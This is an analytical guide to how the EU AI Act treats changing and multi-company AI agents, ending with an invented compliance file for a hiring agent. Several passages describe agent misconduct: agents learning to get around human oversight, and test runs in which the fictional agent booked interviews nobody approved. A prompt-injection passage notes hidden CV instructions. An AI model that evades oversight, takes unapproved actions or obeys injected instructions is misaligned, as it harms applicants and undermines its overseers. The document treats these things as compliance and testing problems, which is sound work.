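Changing the loan agent's access to the credit register from read to write is clearly relevant to compliance, because the agent could then damage the record of someone who never applied for a loan. It is less clear when wider permissions also change the agent's purpose. Suppose the provider lets the agent approve loans under €1,000 by itself. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists a move from decision support to automated decisions as a change of purpose. The Commission's draft classification guidelines suggest otherwise, because they state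 that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. On either view, the agent would need a new assessment, because its human oversight would no longer be what the provider assessed.

### Changes that nobody at the provider makes

Memory and outside tools can change an agent's behaviour even when the provider does nothing. Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and does not specify who or what must cause it.

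There is a good argument that such changes count, because Article 43(4) exempts pre-determined changes in systems that learn, and the exemption would be pointless if automatic changes never counted. But both examples in recital 128 are actions by a developer. Nannini and colleagues add that the Blue Guide's test was meant for separate events such as software patches, whereas an agent's behaviour can shift gradually, with no moment at which anyone modified it. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

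The argument from Article 43(4) seems stronger, but only for changes inside the system. An agent's memory is part of the system, so a memory that alters the agent's recommendations changes the system. But if an employer redesigns its payslips, the agent performs worse without having changed.

A supplier's change to a tool falls between the two. If the technical file treats the tool as a component, the system has changed. If the tool is an outside service, such as the credit register, the change is more like the new payslips. The applicant suffers the same harm in both cases, so the provider's decision about a new assessment should not depend on where it drew the system boundary in its diagram. If the agent stops because a tool's version has changed, the provider should go through the five steps before restarting it. A daily test with known answers can catch changes that the supplier did not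 announce.

A provider still has other duties if a shift in behaviour does not count as a "change". Article 15 requires consistent performance, and Article 20 requires corrective action if the system no longer complies. That corrective action may itself be a substantial modification. For example, if the provider retrains its payslip reader to handle the new format, it has to take that change through the procedure too.

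### Small updates that add up

Suppose ten updates each raise the loan agent's rate of wrongful refusals by 0.3 percentage points. Each increase looks negligible compared with the previous version, but together they raise the rate from 6% to 9%, which exceeds the provider's own limit of 8%.

CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Routine updates would normally stay outside the rules, with the check as a backstop. CERRE presents this only as an option and says the Commission should weigh it against the extra work for providers.

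A provider that always compares the agent with the assessed version will catch the problem in this example at the seventh update, when the rate reaches 8.1%. The periodic check is more valuable for effects that aren't measured numerically. One update might shorten the agent's explanations, a second might move the applicant's figures to another page, and a third might make "approve" the default button. No test would fail, but after all three the officer would hardly review anything. Someone who compared the current screens with the original ones once or twice a year would notice the change.

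### Whether it is still the same agent

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats substantial modification as a version of the old philosophical question of when a changing object stops being the same object. He argues that an AI system remains the same system as long as its function, the requirements it has to meet, and the level at which it meets them do not change.

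In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find that the explanations have become useless to patients' families. Despite the stable accuracy, it is no longer the same system under Ferrario's test unless the provider determined the changes in advance.

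The "level" in this test can be expressed mathematically. Let *m(t)* be the list of all measurements of the system at time *t*, such as its accuracy and its resistance to attacks. A function *L* sorts each possible list into one of a few levels, so the system's level at time *t* is:

T(t) = L(m(t))

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with a system measured only by accuracy, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. If its accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the system stays in the top level, but a further fall to 0.89 moves it down a level. Ferrario would have the provider consider a new assessment when the system crosses a boundary, so tiny fluctuations within a level don't trigger one.

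His proposal to combine all the measurements into one indicator is riskier. He would tolerate a temporary decline in one quality if the others remained high. But the Act's requirements apply separately, so excellent accuracy does not make up for a stop button that no longer works. A provider could avoid this problem by letting the worst result determine the level.

A change that stays within a level can still matter to the people who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", where an expert user cannot tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input. A loan officer may have learned over a year that the agent reads photographed payslips well. If an update makes it worse at this but keeps the overall error rate within the limit, she may go on trusting it.

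Ferrario and Hatherley propose a second, lower threshold at which the provider informs users of a change although no new assessment is necessary. They reject telling users nothing, and also telling them about every update, because that would bury the important ones. For the loan agent, the notice could read: "From 1 March, check the salary yourself if the payslip is a photograph." The proposal is conceptual, so it is not evidence that officers would act on such notices. It fits Article 13, since instructions that overstate the agent's current accuracy would no longer be correct.

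### The claim that drifting agents cannot comply

Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently be sold lawfully in the EU. Their examples of drift include an agent finding new ways to use its tools, building up a memory that changes how it works, and learning to get around human oversight.

The first premise is that a provider must be able to show that its agent still behaves as assessed, and to detect when it doesn't. This is based on the articles on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. The premise is sound if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the drift, because Article 72 requires it to evaluate continuous compliance, and it cannot do that without a way to notice failures. If "untraceable" means only that nobody can explain the cause, the premise is too strong, since a provider that sees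 wrongful refusals rise to 9% can stop the agent without knowing why they rose.

The second premise is that some agents drift without anyone being able to detect it. Their evidence for this is mixed. They cite a study by Rath which found that drift in groups of agents is measurable, although it does not progress steadily and current monitoring tools are not designed to find it. They also say that no suitable methods for evaluating this kind of drift have been published yet. This is a serious problem for an agent with an open-ended memory and tools it finds for itself. The loan agent has fixed tools and carries nothing over between applicants, so it has far fewer ways to drift.

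The amending regulation has since postponed the high-risk duties, so the third premise, that the requirements are already binding, is not yet true. Even after the new dates, Article 111(2) may exempt an older agent until its design changes significantly, and drift alone probably would not count as a design change.

Once the duties apply, a high-risk agent cannot comply if its provider cannot tell when the agent has stopped meeting the requirements. This rules out some designs but not high-risk agents in general.

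### How a provider detects a change

Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. For an agent, a log of inputs and outputs is not enough. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of the tool list, the memory and the rules that limit what the agent may do, so that the provider can rerun an old case under the old conditions. They argue that a provider without these snapshots cannot distinguish drift from the ordinary variation between an agent's runs.

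A calculation shows why this is difficult. Suppose that each month the provider runs the loan agent on 200 different past applications from people who repaid their loans. At a wrongful refusal rate of 6%, it should expect about 12 wrongful refusals. The standard deviation is:

√(200 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 3.4

In about 95% of months, the count will therefore lie between roughly 5 and 19. A count of 17 is a rate of 8.5%, above the 8% limit, but it could easily be due to chance. Three such months in a row would give 51 wrongful refusals in 600 cases, where the provider expected 36, and a total that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In a good monitoring plan, the provider states in advance how many cases it will check and what result will make it act.

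A borrower may take years to repay, so the provider cannot rely on loan outcomes alone to warn it of a problem. It can also compare incoming documents with those it used in testing, a common method that Ferrario and Hatherley describe. If the share of photographed payslips rises from 5% to 40%, the provider knows that its test results may no longer hold before any borrower defaults.

They also note that fixed alarm thresholds often work badly when conditions keep changing, and that engineers therefore use thresholds that adapt to recent data. Adaptive thresholds are useful for spotting sudden faults, but they are unsuitable as the only test for a substantial modification, because slow drift does not trigger the alarm if the threshold shifts with the agent. At least one test therefore has to compare the current agent with the version that was assessed.

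The monitoring plan under Article 72 combines these checks with information from deployers. An officer may notice that the agent has become stricter before any statistical test detects the change, so the plan should give her an easy way to report it.

Some failures are serious incidents, which the provider must also report to the authorities under Article 73. These include serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A loan agent that has started to discriminate against women could be such a breach. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, describes draft Commission guidance on how to assess whether the AI caused the incident and when a provider counts as aware of it.

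When a provider investigates an incident, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. Before engineers edit the prompt to fix the agent, the provider should therefore stop the agent if necessary, save its complete state and inform the authorities.

### How other laws treat software changes

Other product laws have dealt with the same problem for longer, or in more detail.

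| Rules | Approach |
|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing a risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose |
| EU guidance on medical-device software | A flowchart, with examples of significant and non-significant changes |
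| US framework for medical AI software | The maker sets out in advance what may change and how it will control the changes |

CERRE recommends the medical-device guidance as a model because it gives concrete examples. However, that guidance was written for a transitional rule, to help manufacturers decide whether an older device loses its temporary treatment under the previous law. That question is closer to Article 111(2) than to Article 3(23), so the guidance's format is more useful to AI providers than its answers.

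The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest match, since its definition has almost the same structure. CERRE describes draft guidance under which a software update is more likely to be substantial if it opens new routes of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the final, non-binding version on 27 July 2026, which replaces that draft and includes 67 practical examples across all its topics. A provider should use the final version, especially as the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after those for Annex III systems.

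The same update can still need a new assessment under one law but not the other. A tool that lets the loan agent send email creates both a security risk and a risk of wrongful refusals, but an instruction to penalise gaps in employment may be unfair to parents without making the agent easier to attack.

The American framework is the most useful for writing a plan. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that it combines a description of the permitted changes with a protocol for making them safely. Without the protocol, a plan would allow a provider to change its product but give it no way to tell whether a change went wrong.

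### Limits that work and limits that don't

A usable limit on planned changes identifies what may change, how far, which tests come first and what happens if one fails:

> We may replace the model with a later version from the same supplier, at most twice a year. The prompt, tools and permissions stay the same during a replacement. The new version must pass all tests in Annex H, with wrongful refusals of no more than 7%. If it fails any test, we keep the old version. Banks receive the new error rates 30 days before the replacement.

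Compare this with a plan that tries to foresee everything:

> We may update models, prompts, tools and permissions from time to time to improve performance.

The second plan does not meet Article 43(4), which requires the provider to determine both the changes and the system's performance in advance. The plan specifies neither, so the provider cannot have assessed what it describes. If it were valid, no update could be a substantial modification and Article 3(23) would have no effect. An inspector can test any plan by asking the provider to name a realistic change that the plan does not allow.

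Ferrario considers it "practically untenable" for a provider to anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially for systems based on generative AI.

One reason is the number of combinations. Suppose a plan allows three versions each of the model, the prompt, the tool list and the memory rules. If the provider tests the original agent and then each alternative separately, it tests nine configurations (1 + 4 × 2). But the plan permits 81 (3⁴), and a new prompt that works with the old model may fail with a new one. The provider can either test the combinations it expects to use or, as in the first plan, allow only one component to change at a time and retest the complete agent after each change.

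## Who is responsible when others configure or connect the agent

Customers rename agents, change their settings and connect them to other software. Some of these changes make the customer a provider, who then needs their own technical file and conformity assessment. Article 25 sets out when this happens and what help the customer can expect from the original provider and other suppliers.

### Three ways to become the provider

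Under Article 25(1) of the amended Act (Osborne Clarke's copy), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three cases.

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service | A staffing agency sells a software company's hiring agent under the agency's brand |
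| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A retailer adds video analysis to a hiring agent |
| Changes the purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk | A bank starts judging loan applicants with an office assistant |

The staffing agency and the software company can agree that the software company keeps the provider's duties. The Act has no such provision for the retailer or the bank, so neither can hand its new duties back by contract.

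A customer that does none of these things remains a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report problems. An employer must also inform workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

The rule on changed purposes may not work for regulated products. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses patients with a general chatbot. The doctor becomes a provider only if the chatbot becomes high-risk under Article 6, which depends on whether medical-device law requires an outside assessment. But the EU's Court of Justice, ruling on an earlier medical-device law, looked at what the manufacturer intended, and the chatbot's maker intended no medical use. Hacker and Holweg argue that the doctor should count as a provider anyway, because the rule would otherwise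 have no effect for such products. Their aim is sensible, but the rule's wording hardly supports this reading. They would prefer an amendment, but the 2026 changes to Article 25 did not include one.

### What the original provider still owes

The original provider stops being the provider only of the "specific AI system" that someone else has changed. If a vendor supplies 50 retailers and one of them rebuilds the agent, the vendor keeps its duties for the other 49.

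It must also cooperate closely with the retailer that has become a provider. The 2026 amendment spelled out what Article 25(2) requires, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For an agent, the failure modes may be the most useful item. For example, a vendor that has seen its agent skip attachments in long runs must tell the new provider.

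This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Such a ban makes sense only for a system that was not already high-risk, so it cannot help the vendor of a hiring agent. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify where the ban should appear and whether the vendor must back it with technical safeguards.

The exception is badly drafted. Read literally, it makes all of Article 25(2) inapplicable, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. A vendor that banned high-risk uses could then be worse off than one that said nothing. The rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documentation, so authorities will probably limit the exception to those.

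### Why suppliers may still have to help

Article 25(4) contains a separate duty for suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, model, tool, service, component or process it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that ban high-risk uses are not exempt.

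In CERRE's example of a CV filter, a company licenses a general-purpose system and connects to it through its programming interface. The company's tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company is clearly the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE bases this conclusion on the change of purpose in Article 25(1)(c). The company is also a provider under the ordinary definition, because it has developed a new system and uses it under its own name.

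The vendor's duties are less clear because two descriptions fit the same facts. If the company has changed the purpose of the vendor's system, Article 25(2) applies and a clear ban ends the vendor's duty to cooperate. If the company has built a new system with the vendor's system as a component, Article 25(4) applies and the ban may not end that duty. DATUREX's *Recital 85* says that providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate in both situations "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation", which a vendor could read as a reference to the ban.

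*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to CERRE's paper on changing systems, proposes that the supplier duty should arise only if the supplier has a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. A clear ban on high-risk uses would be evidence that no such contract existed, unless the supplier had advertised its product for such uses or knowingly accepted one.

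Article 25(4) does not contain this condition, though the result would be fair, since a vendor can hardly sign an agreement about a use it has forbidden and doesn't know about. Apple and Microsoft, which could benefit from a narrower duty, were among the companies that gave support or input to the series, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the content. Until the Commission or a court adopts his reading, a vendor should not assume that a ban ends both duties.

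Agents add another difficulty because they can call an outside service during a task. The operator of a search engine may not know that a hiring agent is using it, and will not sign an agreement with every agent's provider. The exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't solve this, because a service can be free to use without an open-source licence. Schnurr's reading would leave such services outside the duty. For now, the safest course for the provider of a high-risk system is to restrict its agent to services it has a contract for.

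### A retailer that reconfigures its hiring system

In another of CERRE's cases, a retailer buys a high-risk system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department then makes changes, and who is responsible depends on the type of change.

| Change | Does the retailer become the provider? |
|---|---|
| It evaluates existing employees for promotion, feeds in their attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Very likely, unless the original assessment covered this |
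| It uses the system for all its jobs, including management | Unclear, but probably, since the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop jobs |
| It regularly retrains the system on the past year's applications | Depends on whether the vendor planned for this and on how the results change for different groups |
| It changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Probably not, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
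| The vendor replaces the underlying model | No, because the vendor made the change and has to decide whether it needs a new assessment |

An agent's settings menu may offer options that the vendor never assessed. Suppose the vendor tested shortlists of 20 to 50 out of every 100 applicants, but the menu also lets customers choose five. A retailer that chooses five may not know that nobody assessed that setting. The vendor should state the tested range in the instructions and make the software reject anything outside it.

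A free-text prompt is harder to limit than a numeric setting. If customers can add instructions such as "prefer people who live nearby", the vendor cannot assess everything they might write, and a customer could become a provider by typing one sentence. CERRE points out that the breadth of the vendor's initial assessment also determines how much of the later work its customers have to do.

### Staff who use a general assistant

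The employer described earlier is a less certain case. Its HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant for summaries and comparisons, and CERRE leaves open whether this makes the employer a provider.

The answer is probably different for summaries and comparisons. A summary resembles the preparatory tasks that the Act exempts, although it can influence the decision if it leaves out an important qualification. A systematic comparison is much closer to evaluating candidates, which Annex III covers even if a person makes the final choice.

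As with the retailer's new shop in Lyon, it also matters whether the employer chose this use. One employee who uses the assistant this way against company policy has not clearly changed its purpose on the employer's behalf, but managers who know about it and let it continue probably have.

In CERRE's parallel example, university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand. Drafting questions does not evaluate any student. A sample solution can affect grades, especially if it is wrong, but the teacher still assesses each answer, so this use is probably outside Annex III too.

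An employer can reduce the uncertainty with a short rule for its staff:

> You may use the assistant to translate a CV or change its layout. Do not ask it to compare, score or recommend candidates.

### A hospital that links four systems

CERRE's hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
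- **System B** suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious if A rates the patient as high-risk.
- **System C** monitors patients on the ward. It sounds the alarm earlier for those A rated as high-risk and later for those A rated as low-risk, to avoid too many alarms.
- **System D** helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's results.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Suppose A used to rate 60 of every 200 patients as high-risk and now rates 40. Ward alarms for the other 20 now go off later, although nobody decided to watch those patients less closely. A's new ratings may be correct, but C's vendor set the alarms to suit the old ones.

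A's vendor planned the update in its initial assessment, so the update is probably not a substantial modification of A. Under Article 72, the vendors of B and C must monitor how their systems perform in use, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. The hospital must monitor all four systems and report problems.

It is unclear who is responsible for the combination. The hospital connected the systems but did not modify any of them, and CERRE does not say whether the result is a new system with the hospital as its provider. Under Schnurr's reading of the supplier duty in Article 25(4), A's vendor would not have to warn C's vendor, because the vendors have contracts with the hospital and not with one another.

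Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so its contracts should require notice before any update. Before accepting an update, it should run stored patient cases through all four systems. The same applies to a company that connects agents from different suppliers.

### What a model developer must document

An agent's provider usually needs information about a model that another company developed. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to providers that intend to integrate the model into their systems. The documentation must enable those providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The more detailed documentation under Annex XI is for the authorities.

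| What the agent's provider must document | What Annex XII supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its place in the architecture | Release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, ways to connect other software | A promise to keep the version unchanged |
| Training data | Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it | The number of data points and the methods for detecting bias, which only Annex XI requires |
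| Accuracy for the intended purpose | No test results | Results for the agent's own task |
| Permitted uses | The tasks the developer intends and its acceptable-use policy | Permission for the agent's use, if the policy bans it |

The documentation is therefore a good start for describing the agent's components but contributes little to the test reports. The provider should read the acceptable-use policy first, because a ban on using the model for hiring decisions could rule it out.

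The provider can ask for more than Annex XII lists, since the annex is only a minimum and the documentation must help the provider comply. Hacker and Holweg read Article 53(1)(b) as covering what the provider needs for risk management, data governance and transparency. But the developer may protect its trade secrets. Developers of open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b) unless the model poses systemic risk. However, the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models.

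A company that repurposes a finished assistant has a weaker claim, because it has not integrated the model itself. The assistant's vendor must help the company under Article 25(2), but may know little about a model it bought from another company. Hacker and Holweg think it is almost impossible for the repurposing company to meet the data-governance rules, and they propose extending the duty to cooperate to model developers.

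Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed on such an extension. The legislators adopted only part of it. The amended Article 25(4) names AI models, but Article 25(2) still covers only the provider of the original system.

### Agents that work together across companies

Coordination is easier to document when one company controls all the agents. Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, distinguishes this arrangement from interactions that cross company boundaries. A provider whose hiring agent delegates work to the provider's own smaller agents can test them together, but it cannot do so when the hiring agent arranges interviews with assistants that the applicants chose.

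Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers. They doubt that disclosure duties can solve the problem when so many companies share responsibility. The hospital case supports their doubt, since every vendor could disclose everything about its own system without any vendor testing the combination.

Security also depends on more than one company. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for listing familiar attacks on AI systems but not prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads. The Act does not name prompt injection, but it does list inputs designed to make the model err, and a hidden instruction is arguably one of these. A provider should therefore test for prompt injection, including in messages from other companies' agents.

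Hacker and Holweg call for shifting oversight to the orchestration layer, the part of a multi-agent system that coordinates the agents. This layer divides a task into steps, assigns them to agents, passes files between agents and resolves contradictions. It can also pause the work until a person approves it. Oversight makes sense there because one person cannot follow 20 agents at once but can approve a plan before they carry it out.

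Their proposals are more modest. Of the three that concern the AI Act, one would require a fixed schedule for human oversight of autonomous agents in high-risk uses, with minimum review intervals and written results. The other two would extend cooperation to model developers and clarify the rule on changed purposes for regulated products. None is a specific rule for the orchestration layer, though the first comes closest.

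Hacker and Holweg also consider a new legal category for general-purpose agents that other companies build on. One example is an agent for evaluating people that customers could use in hiring, university admissions or medical triage. Checking the agent once at the source would be more efficient than having every customer repeat the work. The software around a model can also add risks that the rules for models don't cover. But they note that much of the risk comes from the model, which the Act already regulates, and that new rules would burden small companies. They conclude that reform is not urgent.

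That conclusion is reasonable where one company runs the coordinating agent, because that company can document and test the whole system. It is less convincing where agents from several companies interact directly and nobody coordinates them, and a rule for the orchestration layer would not help there either.

### What the contract should settle

According to Schnurr's *Rules for High Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office was still developing its guidelines on these rules around June 2026. Companies signing a contract now should check whether the guidelines have been published. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model contract terms.

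Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general information, share sensitive details only with the customer, and let a trusted third party verify the most confidential material. He also distinguishes between information the supplier must send without being asked, such as notice of an update, and information the customer has to request. The terms below apply these ideas to the company that built the CV filter and the vendor of the general-purpose system.

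| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The vendor accepts that the company ranks applicants for office jobs with the system |
| Initial information | The vendor supplies known risks, failure modes, test methods and data-quality checks, and states which version they cover |
| Updates | The vendor gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old version available during that time |
| Questions | A named contact answers within ten working days if the company shows which legal duty requires the information |
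| Logs | The vendor states what its service records, and supplies the relevant logs if the company suspects a risk |
| Incidents | Each side informs the other within two days, which leaves time to meet the general 15-day reporting deadline |
| Trade secrets | An independent laboratory checks confidential test data and reports the result to the company |
| The vendor's own suppliers | The vendor obtains matching commitments from the model's developer |
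| End of the contract | The company may keep the documents it needs for its technical file for ten years |

The commitment about the vendor's own suppliers matters because the company may have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, since a provider may not know all the suppliers. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) says little about the duties further up that chain, so each contract has to create them.

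A contract can also require one side to compensate the other, but this does not change who must answer to the authorities. If the customer can configure the agent, the contract should therefore say where the vendor's assessment ends. For the retailer's hiring system, it could read:

> The customer may shortlist 20 to 50 of every 100 applicants for entry-level shop jobs, which is the range our assessment covers. The customer must ask us before it changes the prompt, adds data or uses the system for other jobs. We will say in writing whether our assessment covers the change. If it does not, the customer must drop the change or carry out its own assessment, for which we will supply the documents in Annex B.

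## A worked example: the documents for a hiring agent

Veldkamp Software, its customer Ostra Logistics and all the figures in their documents are made up. Veldkamp sells Dockhand, an agent that reads applications for warehouse jobs, ranks the candidates, books interviews and drafts replies. Dockhand has four tools and runs on a language model that Veldkamp rents from another company. Veldkamp releases Dockhand in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties for Annex III uses start to apply.

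### The purpose statement

> Dockhand helps recruiters at logistics companies in the Netherlands and Belgium fill jobs for pickers, packers and forklift drivers. It reads applications in Dutch, French and English and ranks candidates against the criteria in the published vacancy. It books interviews with candidates a recruiter has selected and drafts replies for a recruiter to send. It handles up to 300 applications per vacancy. It cannot reject candidates, send email or search the internet. A trained recruiter must read an application before rejecting the candidate. Dockhand is not for other jobs, for promotions or dismissals, or for monitoring employees.

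### The inventory of actions

| Tool | What Dockhand may do | What the software blocks | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application reader | Read candidates' records and the vacancy in the customer's applicant database | Changing or deleting records | Candidates, and referees named in their CVs |
| Ranking list | Show each candidate's position, with reasons, on the recruiter's screen | Hiding or removing a candidate | Candidates |
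| Calendar | Book a free slot after a recruiter clicks "invite" | Booking anyone else, moving other meetings | Candidates and interviewers |
| Draft folder | Save a reply as a draft | Sending it | Candidates |

The entry for recruitment agents in the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues includes two features that Dockhand lacks: a first screening by chat and a connection to the internal HR database. Veldkamp left out the chat because the agent would have to judge candidates' answers, and that would need separate tests. It left out the database connection because Dockhand is not for decisions about existing employees.

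Candidates can ask for a sign-language interpreter or a longer interview when they choose a slot. These requests could reveal a disability, and Dockhand also ranks candidates, so the calendar stores the requests where the ranking component cannot access them.

### The classification record

> Dockhand is high-risk under Annex III, point 4(a), because it filters job applications and evaluates candidates. None of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. Ranking is not a narrow procedural task (a), because it judges candidates against one another. Dockhand ranks candidates before a recruiter has assessed them, so there is no completed human activity to improve (b) and no completed decision to compare with earlier ones (c). A position in the ranking evaluates a particular candidate, so it is more than preparation (d). Dockhand also profiles candidates, because it uses their personal data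 to predict how well they would do the job, and profiling alone rules out all four exceptions.

Veldkamp checked each function against the recruitment examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| Dockhand's function | Closest example in the draft | Classification of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads applications | A tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
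| Ranks candidates | A matching tool that produces scores or a list such as "top 5 candidates" | High-risk |
| Books interviews | A tool that finds times that suit recruiters and candidates | Exempt |
| Drafts replies | A tool that sends personalised acknowledgements | Exempt |

The ranking function makes the whole system high-risk, because Veldkamp sells the four functions as one system. In the Commission's ranking example, the tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its output is a primary input for their decisions. The acknowledgement example would not cover all of Dockhand's replies, because some are rejections.

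Veldkamp could sell a smaller product that only books interviews and checks forklift certificates. The draft exempts a tool that checks professional accreditations against official registers and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The certificate check would probably be exempt too if it used an official register and left the recruiter to deal with any problem. Veldkamp would still have to record its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the product.

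Some other products for the job market are outside point 4(a). The draft's examples are a checker for discriminatory wording in job advertisements and a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs. The CV tool influences who gets the job, but the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

### Three entries from the technical file

The entry on the model, under point 2(a) of Annex IV:

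> Dockhand uses version 4.1 of the supplier's model. We did not train or fine-tune the model. The supplier gives 120 days' notice before withdrawing a version. The supplier told us what types of data it used for training, but not whether the data included CVs.

The entry on human oversight, under point 2(e):

> The screen shows every candidate, including the lowest-ranked. The "reject" button works only after the recruiter has opened the application. "Pause" stops Dockhand at once. Interviews it has already booked stay in the calendar, and drafts stay unsent.

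The entry on memory, under points 2(b) and 2(f):

> When a recruiter corrects a ranking, Dockhand may store a short note that explains a criterion in the vacancy, such as "a reach-truck certificate counts as forklift experience". Each customer has its own notes, up to 200. They contain no names and expire after 12 months. We save a copy every night.

### The tests

Veldkamp collected 2,400 past applications and had two experienced recruiters judge each one without seeing Dockhand's ranking. A third recruiter settled disagreements. Veldkamp then built 40 test vacancies, each with 60 applications, half from suitable candidates. A suitable candidate counts as missed if Dockhand ranks them in the bottom half.

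Veldkamp set the limit for this error at 10% because recruiters who ranked the same applications without Dockhand missed 11%.

| Measurement | Threshold | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates missed | At most 10% | 1,200 | 96 (8.0%) |
| Women and men missed | Gap of at most 3 points | 480 women, 720 men | 43 (9.0%) and 53 (7.4%), gap 1.6 |
| Candidates aged 50 or over and younger candidates missed | Gap of at most 3 points | 300 and 900 | 27 (9.0%) and 69 (7.7%), gap 1.3 |
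| Candidates with and without a career break of over a year missed | Gap of at most 3 points | 240 and 960 | 20 (8.3%) and 76 (7.9%), gap 0.4 |
| Candidate changes halves when only the first name changes from a man's to a woman's | At most 1% | 1,000 pairs | 6 (0.6%) |
| Candidate changes halves when the CV also mentions a hearing impairment | At most 1% | 400 pairs | 2 (0.5%) |
| Hidden instruction in a CV improves its rank | At most 1% | 500 | 3 (0.6%) |
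| Recruiters notice a suitable candidate whom testers moved to the bottom | At least 85% | 240 | 211 (87.9%) |
| Runs with an unauthorised action that the software blocked | At most 0.5% | 3,000 | 9 (0.3%) |
| Runs with an unauthorised action that Dockhand completed | None | 3,000 | 0 |

Dockhand failed the last test on its first attempt. In two of 3,000 runs, it booked an interview for a candidate whom no recruiter had selected, because the instruction to wait for the recruiter was only in the prompt. Veldkamp moved the check into the calendar software and repeated all the tests, using new cases for the 3,000 runs. The table shows the second set of results.

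These invented results are not typical of agents whose software leaves unauthorised actions possible, as the tests by Zhang and colleagues showed.

The gap between women and men passes, but the sample is too small to prove that the true gap is below 3 points. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.090 × 0.910 / 480 + 0.074 × 0.926 / 720) ≈ 0.016

The 95% range is therefore about 1.6 ± 3.2 points, so the true gap could be as high as 4.8. Veldkamp would need about five times as many applications to bring the upper end down to 3. The name test is more sensitive to direct bias because it compares each application with itself. But it cannot detect indirect bias, such as a penalty for part-time work that affects more women than men.

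### The plan for pre-determined changes

> 1. **Model.** We may adopt a later version from the same supplier, at most twice a year. The prompt, tools and permissions stay the same. The new version must pass every test, and at most 10% of the 2,400 test candidates may change halves compared with version 4.1.
> 2. **Memory.** Dockhand may store notes as described in the memory entry. Every month we rerun the 2,400 applications with each customer's notes. Dockhand may miss at most 10% of suitable candidates, the gap between groups may be at most 3 points, and at most 5% of candidates may change halves compared with an empty memory.
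> 3. **Failed tests.** If a new model fails, we keep the old one. If a customer's notes fail, we restore the last copy that passed and inform the customer within two working days.
> 4. **Everything else.** This plan does not cover new tools, prompts, permissions or data sources.

Each of the following three events starts from the assessed version of Dockhand, so they do not build on one another.

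### Event 1: the supplier releases a new model

The supplier releases version 4.2 and announces that it will withdraw version 4.1 in 120 days. Veldkamp runs its tests with an empty memory. Seven weeks later the supplier releases version 4.3, and Veldkamp tests that too.

| | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates missed | 96 (8.0%) | 84 (7.0%) | 90 (7.5%) |
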